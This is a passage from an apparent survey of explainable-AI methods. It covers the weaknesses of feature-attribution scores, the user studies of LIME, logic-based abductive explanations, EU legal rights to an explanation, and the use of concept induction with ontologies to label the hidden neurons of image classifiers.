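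**Single pixels have no meaning.** The statement "the pixel in row 80, column 112 has brightness 143" can be true of a photograph of snow, a dog or a car park. Patches of pixels are more meaningful, but a patch in one photograph has no counterpart in the next. Ribeiro and colleagues had this problem when they tried to summarise a classifier by choosing a few representative explanations. They could add up a word's importance across documents, but for images they would have needed a property that patches in different pictures can share, such as a colour histogram. They left that for later work.

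Engineers name columns for other engineers. Zytek and colleagues give two examples, a column called "x12" and one that holds the logarithm of humidity. Many models also can't take a category such as "sibling" as input, so programmers turn each possible value into its own true-or-false column, a step called one-hot encoding. Social workers using one such model therefore had to read "role of child is sibling is FALSE". The usual definitions in the literature would count this feature as interpretable, because it is written in English words and people chose the features by hand. Six clinicians with an average of 17.5 years of experience had a related problem with SHAP scores for predictions of complications after heart surgery. They found a score for the mean of a patient's pulse less useful than the pulse trace itself, which they were used to reading.

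**There can be too many features.** The child welfare model had more than 400. Ribeiro and colleagues think it is unreasonable to expect anyone to understand a prediction when hundreds of features contribute to it, even if each weight is available. So they limit LIME to a fixed number of words or patches, usually six or ten in their experiments. An explanation this short can leave out hundreds of small effects that together outweigh the ones it includes.

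**Correlated features make the division of credit arbitrary.** Suppose Bank B adds a column for the applicant's annual income alongside the monthly one. The new column adds no information, and the decisions stay the same. One way to calculate Shapley values fills in missing columns with values consistent with the known ones, so fixing either income column determines the other. Whichever income column is added first then gets the full 0.40 and the other gets nothing, so each gets 0.20 when averaged over all orderings. Debt, still at 0.30, now tops the chart. If the calculation instead fills in each column independently, the credit depends on how training happened to spread the weight between the two columns, so two networks that agree on every real applicant can produce different charts.

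A heat map shows which part of an image influenced a classifier, but not which property of that part mattered. Rudin's objection to such maps applies to a deliberately bad classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues trained to tell wolves from huskies. They used 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier chose "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. An explanation of one mistake highlighted the snowy ground around a husky. The highlighted region is equally consistent with a classifier that detects snow and one that responds to pale pixels near the lower edge, though most people would conclude that the classifier had learned to detect snow. The two classifiers would give different answers for a wolf photographed on white sand.

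Scores for individual features cannot express relations between them. If a classifier labels pictures by whether a cup is standing on a book, the highlighted areas would look much the same for a book lying on a cup. Scores for tabular data have the same limitation. If a bank refuses any loan with repayments above a third of income, the repayment and income columns each get a score, but the chart doesn't show that the bank compares them.

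Some of these problems can be fixed without changing the method. Zytek and colleagues suggest reversing the encoding, so that a screen shows "gender: male" instead of "gender is male: TRUE", and replacing arbitrary age ranges with groups such as infant, toddler and teenager. They also suggest combining the counts of referrals for physical, sexual and emotional abuse into one total. In a data set about forests, each soil type belongs to one of eight geological zones, and an explanation can name the zone when the soil type is too detailed. Grouping soil types by zone already uses a small ontology, as in the oak and maple example. None of these changes provides names for the things in a photograph or a way to state how two objects relate.

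Better wording also cannot resolve confusion caused by the model's behavior. One child welfare expert noticed that the model treated missing birth dates for both parents as a sign of much lower risk, "which I can't imagine is protective". The expert understood the feature but found the model's use of it strange, so an explanation that caused no puzzlement would have been worse.

### Experiments with people

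Ribeiro and colleagues ran three experiments, and feature explanations performed well in all of them. In the first, people chose between two classifiers that sorted online discussion posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". One was trained on the original posts and had picked up accidental clues. For instance, the word "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism. The other was trained on a version without many of these clues. The researchers then tested both classifiers on 1,638 web pages about the two subjects.

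| | Original classifier | Cleaned classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on posts from the same collection | 94.0% | 88.6% |
| Accuracy on web pages | 57.3% | 69.0% |

Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, judged which of two classifiers would do better in the real world. The worse classifier had the higher score on the usual test. The workers knew something about religion but were not experts in machine learning. Each saw up to six posts, with an explanation of up to six words next to each post. The experiment tested four combinations of explanation method and way of choosing the posts, with 100 people for each. Most people picked the better classifier in every combination, and they did best when LIME supplied the explanations and an algorithm chose posts that covered many important words. No group judged from the posts alone, so the experiment doesn't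 show how much the explanations helped beyond what people might have worked out without them.

In the second experiment, Mechanical Turk workers tried to improve the worse classifier by marking words it should ignore. Ten people each saw ten explanations, each containing ten words. The researchers retrained the classifier without the words each person had marked, showed each result to five new people, and repeated the step, which gave 250 classifiers after three rounds. Each round took a person 3.6 minutes on average. Accuracy on the web pages rose, although the workers didn't know the pages existed. The workers also largely agreed with each other. Of the roughly 200 words removed along an average path, 174 were chosen by at least half of the workers.

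The third experiment used the wolf and husky classifier. The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one machine learning course. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions, two of which were wrong, and then the same photographs with explanations.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
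| Mentioned snow as a possible clue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The same students answered the same questions twice, so some might have thought of snow on a second look without any highlighting, but a change from 12 to 25 is still large.

These results suggest that people can use feature explanations at least sometimes. However, the features in the experiments were English words and a patch of snow. Someone who sees "Posting" at the top of a chart about atheism already knows what the word means and that it has nothing to do with religion. The social workers and clinicians saw features that had no such everyday meaning or that behaved in ways they did not expect. Their tasks were also different. People can spot a badly flawed classifier from one feature that obviously should not matter, whereas a social worker has to weigh a family's score when most of the features are at least plausible.

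Zytek and colleagues report an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which participants marked the patches of an image they thought most important for recognising the object. Other images showed only the patches people had picked, or only those a model relied on according to SHAP. People did not necessarily recognise objects better from the patches people had picked than from the model's patches. People's beliefs about what they look at are therefore an uncertain standard for judging a saliency map.

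Little other work has measured these effects directly. Zytek and colleagues searched 19 leading conferences and journals and found 106 papers since 2015 that discussed interpretable features in machine learning. Only one tested how interpretable features were to users, by asking 35 people to calculate a feature's value from its definition. Zytek and colleagues' own paper mainly describes lessons from practice, so it is stronger evidence that these kinds of confusion occur than that any particular rewording prevents them.

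### Exact explanations in the same vocabulary

LIME and SHAP usually work from samples, and exact explanations might be clearer. Abductive explanations are a way to test this, because they come with a proof. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of the input's feature values that guarantees the label whatever values the other features take.

Rocha Filho, da Rocha Neto and Rocha (2026), in *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization*, define this in logic. Let x be the set of statements f₁ = x₁, f₂ = x₂ and so on that describe the input. Let D state the range of each feature (and, for a network, how the network calculates its output), and let P state that the classifier gives the label in question. A subset E of x is an abductive explanation if

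E ∪ D ⊨ P, and E′ ∪ D ⊭ P for every strict subset E′ of E

where ⊨ means "logically implies". To find one, a program starts with all the feature values and tries to drop them one at a time. After each attempt, a solver searches for an input that keeps the remaining values and gets a different label. If there is no such input, the dropped value was unnecessary.

Suppose a bank scores debt, missed payments and income from 0 to 10 and refuses a loan when

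debt + missed payments − income ≥ 5

An applicant has debt 8, missed payments 8 and income 2, which gives a total of 8 + 8 − 2 = 14 and means refusal. To explain the refusal, the program drops each feature that isn't needed to guarantee it. It tries debt first. Even if debt were 0, the total would be 0 + 8 − 2 = 6, which still means refusal, so the program drops debt. It has to keep missed payments, because without them the total could fall to −2, which would not mean refusal. It also has to keep income, because income could otherwise be 10, which would also bring the total to −2. The explanation is therefore "missed payments = 8 and income = 2". If the program had tried missed payments first, the explanation would have been "debt = 8 and income = 2". Both explanations are correct and minimal, and which one the applicant gets depends on the order in which the program tries the features.

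For linear classifiers like this one, the number of checks grows in proportion to the number of features, and each check is fast. For neural networks, Rocha Filho and colleagues translate each unit into linear constraints and a yes-or-no variable for whether the unit is on. The solver then has to search over combinations of these variables, which can take far longer.

An explanation with exact values covers very few cases. For example, a medical conclusion that holds for patients who are 180 cm tall and 56 years old is more informative if it also holds for heights from 175 to 185 cm and ages from 50 to 60. Earlier work widened such ranges in small steps and checked each one. Rocha Filho and colleagues instead use the solver to find the nearest value at which the label changes. For the applicant above, missed payments can fall to 7 before refusal is no longer certain, but widening that range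 this far leaves no room to extend the income range above 2.

The second method, Twostep, avoids this by first widening each range only part of the way. With a setting of one half, the lower limit on missed payments first drops to 7.5, which leaves room for the upper limit on income to rise to 2.25. A second pass then widens the ranges as far as possible, giving "missed payments of at least 7.25 and income of at most 2.25". On 12 data sets, Twostep's explanations covered up to 72.6 per cent more cases on average than those of the one-step method, but Twostep took 55.65 per cent more computing time.

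These explanations meet a stronger standard than fidelity on a sample, since they hold for every input within the stated ranges. However, they give sufficient conditions for refusal and don't show what would change the outcome. The applicant might conclude that an income of 3 would have led to approval, but 8 + 8 − 3 = 13, and the bank would still refuse.

The proof also doesn't make the explanation's vocabulary easier to understand. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the same definition yields a list of possibly thousands of pixels, each with a range of brightness, that together guarantee the label "zoo". The list would be correct, but someone who wanted to know why the photograph got that label would learn nothing from it. The guarantee also covers combinations of values that never occur, such as pictures of random noise. Adding background knowledge to D that rules out impossible inputs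 could shorten the explanations, but for photographs somebody would first have to state that knowledge in terms of pixels.

### The legal demand for intelligible reasons

European law now requires companies to give reasons that accurately describe the system and that the person affected can understand. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, chiefly those made without human involvement that have legal or similarly significant effects. It was long disputed whether this was a right to an explanation. Burkart and Huber wrote only that the regulation "could require" explanations.

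*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in 2025, began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good, which made the refusal harder to understand. An expert for the Vienna court thought she should receive the mathematical formula, her value for each factor and the ranges within which different data receive the same value.

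The Court of Justice instead required the company to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the "procedure and principles actually applied", so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and can contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her to what extent different data would have led to a different result. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

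The words "actually applied" in effect require the explanation to be faithful, and a surrogate that agrees with the classifier only most of the time might not meet that requirement. The explanation must also be "intelligible", however complex the system is. The judgment does not prescribe any format. But a chart of Shapley values fits poorly with the Court's suggestion about different data, because the applicant would get identical charts from Banks A and B even though a change in income has quite different effects at each. An abductive explanation would not show those effects either.

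The EU's AI Act contains a second right, set out on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page. People can ask the organisation that used an AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the main elements of that decision. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring and recruitment, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It also covers decisions that a human makes based on the system's output. It applies only where no other EU law already provides the same right.

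It is not entirely clear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, and the amended wording in Holistic AI's *Article 113* does not list Article 86 among the exceptions. However, the amending regulation of July 2026, available on EUR-Lex, postponed the main obligations for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, and Article 86 depends on that classification. A bank that received a request under Article 86 today could argue that none of its systems legally counts as high-risk yet.

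The European consumer organisation BEUC asked for official guidelines even before this change. In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), BEUC argues that the Court's reading of "meaningful information" should also govern Article 86, and that an explanation should contain enough for a consumer to recognise a breach of the law and complain about it. It also wants companies to provide explanations unprompted and to justify any refusal within a short deadline.

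## Class expressions learned from examples: from image labels to hidden neurons, 2010 to 2026

Trepan, LIME and SHAP describe a classifier in terms of its inputs, or pieces of them. In concept induction, the classifier receives a photograph as pixels, and a separate program receives a description of the same photograph in the terms of an ontology, such as "contains a road and a truck". The program has no access to the pixels or the inside of the classifier. It uses the descriptions and a list of the photographs that got a certain label to search for a class expression that fits those photographs and no others. The resulting expression uses words that people know, but somebody has to supply the descriptions, and an expression can fit the examples for reasons unrelated to the classifier.

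### Searching from the general to the specific

A user supplies an ontology K, a set P of positive examples (say, photographs that the classifier labelled "zoo") and a set N of negative examples (photographs with other labels). The program looks for a class expression E such that

K ⊨ E(p) for every p in P, and K ⊭ E(n) for every n in N

In words, the ontology must imply that each positive example belongs to E, and must not imply this for any negative example.

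The best-known program for the task is DL-Learner, which builds on an algorithm that Jens Lehmann and Pascal Hitzler published in 2010. The search starts from ⊤, the class of all things, which covers every positive example but also every negative one. A refinement operator then turns it into a set of more specific expressions. The operator can swap a class for one of its subclasses (Vehicle becomes Truck), add a condition with ⊓, or require a relation to something (⊤ becomes ∃contains.⊤, "contains something"). Other researchers later counted such steps to measure how general a term is. DL-Learner scores each new expression by

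accuracy(E) = (positive examples covered + negative examples not covered) ÷ (all examples)

It keeps the best ones, refines them again, and continues until an expression is perfect or time runs out. If time runs out, it returns the best approximation so far.

Making a class expression more specific can remove examples it covers but never add any, so once a candidate misses a positive example, no refinement of it can be a perfect answer.

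DL-Learner is also biased towards short expressions. Otherwise it could describe each positive example in full, join the descriptions with "or", and classify every example correctly without identifying anything the positive examples have in common.

### Michalski's trains

The standard illustration is a puzzle by Michalski, who also proposed the comprehensibility postulate. The task is to find what distinguishes two groups of trains. Sarker and colleagues describe an encoding in which each train is an individual, the relation hasCar connects it to its cars, and each car belongs to classes such as Open, Rectangular and Short. A simplified version with six invented trains is enough to follow the search.

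| Train | Group | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| A | positive | long open, short closed |
| B | positive | short open, short closed |
| C | positive | short closed, long closed |
| D | negative | long closed, short open |
| E | negative | long open, short open |
| F | negative | long closed, long open |

These are some of the candidates the program would meet on the way down from ⊤:

| Expression | Positives covered | Negatives covered | Accuracy |
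|---|---|---|---|
| ⊤ | 3 | 3 | 3/6 |
| ∃hasCar.Long | 2 | 3 | 2/6 |
| ∃hasCar.Short | 3 | 2 | 4/6 |
| ∃hasCar.Closed | 3 | 2 | 4/6 |
| ∃hasCar.Closed ⊓ ∃hasCar.Short | 3 | 1 | 5/6 |
| ∃hasCar.(Closed ⊓ Short) | 3 | 0 | 6/6 |

"Has a long car" does not cover train B, so no more specific version of it can work. "Has a short car" and "has a closed car" each cover two negative trains. Requiring both still covers train D, which has one closed car and a different car that is short. The expression excludes every negative train only when both conditions apply to the same car. DL-Learner gives the same expression, ∃hasCar.(Closed ⊓ Short) ("has a car that is closed and short"), for Michalski's original trains.

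### What ECII gives up for speed

Every time DL-Learner scores a candidate, it calls a reasoner, a program that works out what an ontology implies. This is fast for a handful of trains but very slow for large ontologies. In *Efficient Concept Induction for Description Logics*, Sarker and Hitzler (2018) report that a single run on scene photographs could easily take more than two hours, and that the application could easily need thousands of runs.

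Their alternative, ECII, calls the reasoner once, to list the members of every class, and then checks candidates by comparing lists. It also assembles expressions directly instead of searching step by step. It first forms short conditions such as "a vehicle but not a truck or a bus", with at most three classes each by default, and keeps the 50 that score best. It then joins up to three of these with "or", again keeps the best, and builds its answers from them.

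ECII can therefore miss the best expression, and it cannot produce any expression outside its fixed pattern. The pattern has no ∀, for example, so ECII could not produce "everything it contains is something other than a floor". By default it also discards every class that occurs among both the positive and the negative examples. Because it checks lists instead of reasoning afresh, the score it gives an expression can be wrong, so Sarker and Hitzler used a full reasoner to measure the accuracies below.

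| Task | Statements in the ontology | DL-Learner | ECII |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michalski's trains | 273 | 0.01 s, accuracy 1.000 | 0.05 s, accuracy 1.000 |
| Moral judgements | 4,666 | 0.1 s, accuracy 1.000 | 5.47 s, accuracy 0.785 |
| Scene photographs | 7,300 | 983 s, accuracy 1.000 | 20.8 s, accuracy 0.673 |
| Scene photographs, larger set | 12,193 | stopped at 4,500 s, accuracy 0.375 | 51 s, accuracy 0.937 |

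On the moral judgements, DL-Learner found a perfect answer in the single class "guilty". ECII took over fifty times as long, and its answers included "plan not known, or not careful, or guilty". It scored its answers at 1.000, although their true average was 0.785. On the larger set of photographs, DL-Learner ran for 75 minutes and returned only "contains something". ECII is therefore mainly useful where DL-Learner would make little progress, and the studies of hidden neurons in scene classifiers needed a program that could handle very large ontologies.

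### Six photographs of warehouses

In 2017, Sarker and colleagues were the first to propose using DL-Learner to explain neural networks. They used ADE20K, a collection of about 20,000 scene photographs in which people have marked the objects. They chose three photographs labelled "outdoor warehouse" as positive examples and three labelled "indoor warehouse" as negative ones.

For the demonstration, the researchers used the dataset's existing labels in place of a trained neural network's output. The results therefore show what kind of explanation the method gives, but they are not evidence about any classifier.

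For background knowledge, they used the Suggested Upper Merged Ontology (SUMO), which arranges about 25,000 general terms in a hierarchy. They matched each marked object to a SUMO class, or added a class where none existed, and linked the object to its photograph with the relation "contains". They recorded only whether an object was present, and kept only objects that were easy to match.

| Photograph | Objects |
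|---|---|
| Outdoor 1 | road, window, door, wheel, sidewalk, truck, box, building |
| Outdoor 2 | tree, road, window, timber, building, lumber |
| Outdoor 3 | hand, sidewalk, clock, steps, door, face, building, window, road |
| Indoor 1 | shelf, ceiling, floor |
| Indoor 2 | box, floor, wall, ceiling, product |
| Indoor 3 | ceiling, wall, shelf, floor, product |

DL-Learner returned ten solutions. Three each name an object that appears in all the outdoor photographs (a window, a road or a building). Two are negative, requiring that the photograph contain no floor or no ceiling. Another four use Roadway, Transitway, LandTransitway and LandArea, more general terms covering roads that no annotator had written and that SUMO supplied.

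The tenth is "contains a SelfConnectedObject". SUMO defines this as any object that "does not consist of two or more disconnected parts". Sarker and colleagues explain that the class includes roads, so every outdoor photograph satisfies the expression. This doesn't explain why the indoor photographs fail it. For that, SUMO must leave shelves, boxes, walls and floors out of the class, though a shelf seems no more disconnected than a road. The solution is correct given SUMO's hierarchy, but it doesn't help a person understand what makes a warehouse an outdoor one.

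The two negative solutions depend on a different assumption, that the lists of objects are complete. Normally, an unlisted object may still be present, like the unrecorded zookeeper in the earlier example, so DL-Learner can reach "contains no floor" only by making this assumption.

A further experiment compared eight photographs of markets with twelve of warehouses and workrooms. DL-Learner returned ∃contains.SentientAgent, "contains a being that can perceive". All the market photographs show people, but one of the warehouse photographs also shows a man driving a forklift. He is missing from the annotations, so the expression is accurate for them but wrong for the photographs. Sarker and colleagues suggest that a person who read the expression could notice the omission and correct the system.

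In another test, with warehouses as positive examples and workrooms as negative ones, DL-Learner produced the expression "contains neither furniture nor industrial supplies". The second condition was necessary because SUMO does not class a shelf as furniture. If it did, any warehouse photograph with a marked shelf would contradict the expression. The explanation therefore depends on how an ontology engineer chose to classify shelves, which few readers would know.

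With only six photographs, some of the ten solutions may also fit by chance. Suppose an ontology has 1,000 classes, and each applies to a random half of all photographs. The chance that a given class fits all three positive examples and none of the three negative ones is (1/2)⁶, or 1 in 64, so about 16 classes would fit by chance. With ten examples of each kind, the chance is about one in a million, and probably no class would. More photographs reduce chance matches, but they don't separate things that tend to appear together, like the wild animals and fences earlier. A real classifier might also use features that no annotator listed, such as roads, missing ceilings, or daylight.

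### Whether people find the expressions meaningful

Widmer, Sarker and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-Compatible XAI*, asked people to judge ECII's output. They prepared 45 pairs of image sets from ADE20K, with eight photographs of one kind of scene in each set. Each explanation was a list of seven words or short phrases meant to show what distinguished set A from set B, as if a classifier had separated them. Some lists came from ECII, some from people who had looked at the photographs, and some from a partly random procedure. ECII's background knowledge was a large hierarchy of classes taken from Wikipedia.

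Mechanical Turk workers found ECII's word lists for the photographs more meaningful than the partly random lists, but less accurate than the lists people chose.

In *Concept Induction using LLMs*, Barua, Widmer and Hitzler (2024) reused the same image sets but replaced the partly random lists with lists from OpenAI's language model GPT-4. Like ECII, GPT-4 received only the names of the marked objects. Of 300 people recruited, 265 passed the attention checks, and each made 45 choices.

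| Comparison | Preferred | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Human or ECII | human | 83% |
| Human or GPT-4 | human | 69% |
| GPT-4 or ECII | GPT-4 | 63% |

The people who wrote the human lists had an advantage because they saw the photographs and could name the scene. GPT-4 worked from the same object names as ECII and still did better. The best language models are now far better than GPT-4, so their lead over ECII might well be larger today.

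Both experiments tested lists of words rather than class expressions, so participants did not have to work out what ∃ or ¬ meant, or whether two conditions applied to the same object. Participants also judged how well a list described the difference between two groups of pictures, not whether it described what a classifier does.

### Labelling a hidden neuron

Concept induction can also be applied to hidden neurons, the units between a network's input and output. It takes photographs that activate a neuron strongly as positive examples and photographs that activate it weakly as negative ones, and returns a description of what the neuron seems to respond to.

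In *Explaining Deep Learning Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction*, Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023) tried this on a network that sorts photographs into ten kinds of scene, such as kitchens, highways and skyscrapers. They ran ECII with a Wikipedia hierarchy of about two million classes and looked at the first 50 expressions for each neuron. For neuron 5, these reduced to 15 words, including table, chair, floor, ceiling, lamp, painting and window. Most rooms contain nearly all of these. The neuron might respond to one of them, to several, or to indoor scenes in general, and the list doesn't show which.

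Some expressions also need to be read loosely. For example, ∃imageContains.(Table ⊓ Bed) strictly describes an image containing a single object that is both a table and a bed, but Dalal and colleagues read it as an image that shows a table and a bed.

The follow-up added a proper test. In *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods for Hidden Neuron Activation Analysis*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024) studied a layer of 64 neurons just before the output, since neurons there tend to respond to objects and earlier ones to edges and textures. For each neuron they did the following:

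1. They took as positive examples the photographs that activated the neuron to at least 80 per cent of its maximum, and as negative examples those at 20 per cent or below.
2. They ran ECII and used its best expression as the neuron's label.
3. They downloaded up to about 200 new pictures by typing the label into Google Images, and fed four-fifths of them to the network. If at least 80 per cent activated the neuron, they called the label confirmed.
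4. On the remaining fifth, they used a Mann–Whitney U test, which ranks all the activations and checks whether the pictures for this label rank higher than pictures for other labels.

Neuron 1 got the label "cross walk". Of 186 new pictures of pedestrian crossings, 165 (88.7 per cent) activated it, compared with 28.9 per cent of pictures for other labels. The median activation was 4.13 on the 47 pictures held back and 0 on pictures for other labels. Most of the crossing pictures that did not activate the neuron were computer-generated, unlike the photographs in ADE20K.

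Fourteen of the 64 neurons never activated. Of the other 50, 20 got a confirmed label, and 19 of those passed the statistical test. The exception was a neuron labelled "building".

All 50 labels, including the 30 that failed, had scored at least 0.96 on the original photographs by the same accuracy formula. The expression for neuron 60, "paper towels" and "jar", scored 0.999, but none of the 87 new pictures activated the neuron. The original scores are high partly because few photographs activate a neuron strongly. With 10 positive examples and 990 negative ones, an expression that covers nothing scores 0.99. A high score on the original examples is therefore almost no evidence that a label is right, and the method is credible because it also tests labels on new pictures.

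### What a confirmed label means

A confirmed label means less than the captions in the 2024 paper suggest. They define "activate" as reaching 80 per cent of the neuron's maximum, but the results fit a much lower threshold. In the concept induction results, the median activation is exactly zero wherever fewer than half of the other pictures "activate" a neuron and positive wherever more than half do, as would happen if any activation above zero counted.

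By this standard many neurons respond to nearly everything. For 13 of the 20 confirmed neurons, more than half of the pictures for other labels activated them too. Neuron 43, "central reservation" (the strip between the two sides of a motorway), activated for 95.5 per cent of its own pictures and 85.0 per cent of the others. Suppose that one photograph in twenty shows a central reservation. If neuron 43 activates, the probability that the photograph shows one is

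(0.05 × 0.955) ÷ (0.05 × 0.955 + 0.95 × 0.850) ≈ 0.056

which is barely more than the 0.05 one started with. For neuron 1 and pedestrian crossings, the same calculation gives about 0.14. The strength of the activation carries more information, since central reservations produced a median of 8.08 on the held-back pictures and other pictures 3.60. But someone who reads the label as "this neuron detects central reservations" has misunderstood it.

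A neuron can also respond to several things. Of the pictures that activated neuron 1 but showed no crossing, some showed other parts of roads and several showed bushes. ECII's third-best expression for that neuron was "bushes, bush", and 48 per cent of the pictures for that label activated the neuron. Dalal and colleagues think using more than the top expression would improve the labels.

In *Evaluation of Concept Induction in Explainable AI Using Multiple Datasets*, Akkamahadevi, Dalal and Hitzler repeated the procedure with an automated pipeline and newly trained networks. On the original ten kinds of scene they confirmed 15 labels, compared with 19 before. Two other sets of ten scenes gave 17 and 15, all thirty scenes together gave 19, and a set of fifty gave only 7. They suggest that the new categories had too few images, and that with more categories each neuron has to respond to more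 of them. One neuron, labelled "counter and bulletin board", activated for 97.5 per cent of the pictures that matched its label and 96.9 per cent of those that didn't. The label met the 80 per cent threshold and was rejected only by the statistical test.

The researchers also remark that the label of neuron 22 changed from "skyscraper" to "bus and autobus". This is not very surprising, because training starts from random weights, so neuron 22 in the new network has nothing to do with neuron 22 in the old one. A label applies only to one neuron in one trained network, and anyone who retrains the network has to label its neurons again.

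### Other ways to label neurons

In 2024, Dalal and colleagues compared concept induction with CLIP-Dissect and GPT-4. CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, to match each neuron with one of 20,000 common English words, and it needs no annotated objects. GPT-4 received the names of the objects in the positive and negative photographs and proposed what set the two groups apart. To keep the prompt short, the researchers used only one negative photograph for each kind of scene.

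| | Concept induction | CLIP-Dissect | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons with a confirmed label | 20 | 8 | 27 |
| Neurons that also passed the statistical test | 19 | 8 | 25 |

Dalal and colleagues conclude that concept induction did best, mainly because it produced more distinct labels. They count 19 for concept induction, 5 for CLIP-Dissect and 12 for GPT-4, though their detailed results list 18, 5 and 14. GPT-4 explained the most neurons. One of its two failures looks like a misprint, since the z-score of −2.4 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.016, not the printed 0.164.

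Which count matters depends on the purpose. GPT-4's labels were mostly names of whole scenes, such as "Bathroom" and "Street Scene". These are close to the network's own output labels, so they do little to explain its classifications. For the neuron that GPT-4 labeled "Bathroom", ECII proposed "shower stall" and "cistern", which at least identify things in the room that might affect the classification.

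The researchers also argue that CLIP and GPT-4 are themselves opaque, while one can trace how ECII arrived at an expression. That is true, and it helps someone find out why a label is wrong. But it does not make the label more likely to be right, and all three methods had to pass the same test with new pictures.

### Reading ontology classes from a whole layer

Information about an object may be spread over many neurons, so one can train a small classifier for each ontology class that takes all the activations in a layer as its input. The simplest kind computes a score, which is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. The weights are learned from pictures with and without, say, a fire hydrant, and a positive score means that the activations resemble those for a picture with a hydrant. Classifiers for all the relevant classes together produce a set of facts, in the ontology's terms,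 about how the network has represented a picture. A reasoner can then draw conclusions from these facts. Manuel de Sousa Ribeiro and João Leite used this method in *Aligning Artificial Neural Networks and Ontologies towards Explainable AI* (2021) to explain a network's outputs in the ontology's terms.

The 2024 experiments show how much can be missed by examining neurons one at a time. ECII labelled neuron 20 "fire hydrant", but only 5.7 per cent of new hydrant pictures activated it, a smaller share than of other pictures. A small linear classifier using all 64 activations, however, recognised hydrants with 92.5 per cent accuracy on unseen pictures. Accuracy was 91.7 per cent for paper towels, which had failed completely as part of neuron 60's label. Average accuracy was 91.5 per cent for 69 terms from concept induction, 91.6 per cent for CLIP-Dissect's 22 terms and 87.6 per cent for GPT-4's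 21.

These classifiers need labelled pictures for every class, and they do not always work well. *Knowledge graphs for empirical concept retrieval* (2024) took the classes "sport", "fruit" and "motor vehicle", with their subclasses, from the lexical database WordNet and collected pictures and texts for each. The classifiers were generally less accurate in a network's early layers. The paper recommends always testing them and redefining or dropping any class they recognise poorly.

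A more serious problem is that the network may not use what the small classifier finds. Hydrants stand in streets, so activations that help to recognise streets will also help to recognise hydrants, even if the network never uses hydrants to recognise anything else. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept Based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) report an experiment in which the explanation of the label "bathroom" consisted of toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, all of them harder to learn than "bathroom" itself. It would be odd for a network to recognise bathrooms from things that are harder to recognise. They argue that explanations should use only terms that are easy to learn, but add that this alone does not make an explanation correct.

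### Textures instead of objects

All the neuron labels described so far depend on people having marked objects in photographs, and they cover only the last layer before the output. Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (November 2026) removed both restrictions in *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, which studies networks that classify crops, weeds and plant diseases. Earlier work had found that such networks often do well on a patch of 20 by 20 pixels showing little or no plant. On one dataset with two labels, they were about 91 per cent accurate on the patches, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The networks had evidently learned something from the background, and the researchers wanted to know what the neurons respond to in such patches.

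Because nobody can mark objects in a patch of blurred soil, the researchers measured its visual properties, using 338 numbers for features such as edges, coarseness and texture direction. They divided each number's range into intervals and made every interval an ontology class, so that DL-Learner could look for expressions such as "has an edge value in the lowest interval". They did this for five datasets, four network designs, three depths and five positions in the image, and tested each expression on the 30 per cent of images they had held back.

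An expression passed if the activations were significantly higher for the images it covered and the difference was large enough, with a threshold of 0.33 for Cliff's delta. Cliff's delta is the probability that a covered image activates the neuron more than an uncovered one, minus the probability of the reverse. If there are no ties, a delta of 0.33 means that the covered image has the higher activation about two times out of three.

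Of 105,000 combinations of a neuron and a family of properties, 48,013 were tested, and 13,164 of those (27.4 per cent) passed. Chance cannot explain this result, because only about 2,400 tests would have reached significance if no neuron had responded to any of the properties, and more than 22,000 did.

| Depth in the network | Average share that passed |
|---|---|
| Middle | 40.2% |
| Between middle and deep | 26.9% |
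| Deep | 12.0% |

Edge properties passed most often, at 64.5 per cent, but the researchers tested them only in the middle layers, where all properties passed more often. They had asked a language model, Claude Sonnet, which properties to test at each depth. Properties based on how people perceive texture allow a fairer comparison between depths because the researchers tested them at all three. The share of these that passed fell from 55.2 to 46.6 to 33.6 per cent, so the decline with depth is not just a result of testing different properties.

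The share of neurons that such expressions describe did not rise with a network's dependence on background. It was highest for sugarcane, at 40.5 per cent, where dependence was moderate, and lowest for cassava, at 19.2 per cent, where dependence was high.

The study extends concept induction to layers and images for which no list of objects exists, but the resulting descriptions are harder to understand. One of the classes in its ontology covers Gabor filter responses, a measure of texture, between 0.105 and 0.150. A farmer would understand that range no better than a pixel value, even though it is part of an ontology and a logical expression. The same neuron can also pass with several families of properties, which gives it several descriptions that all hold.

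Dalal and colleagues also point out that the associations do not establish which properties influence the network's decisions. Finding out would require changing or removing a texture in the image and checking whether the label changes, an experiment they leave to future work.

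## Ontologies added to decision trees and feature scores, 2019 to 2021

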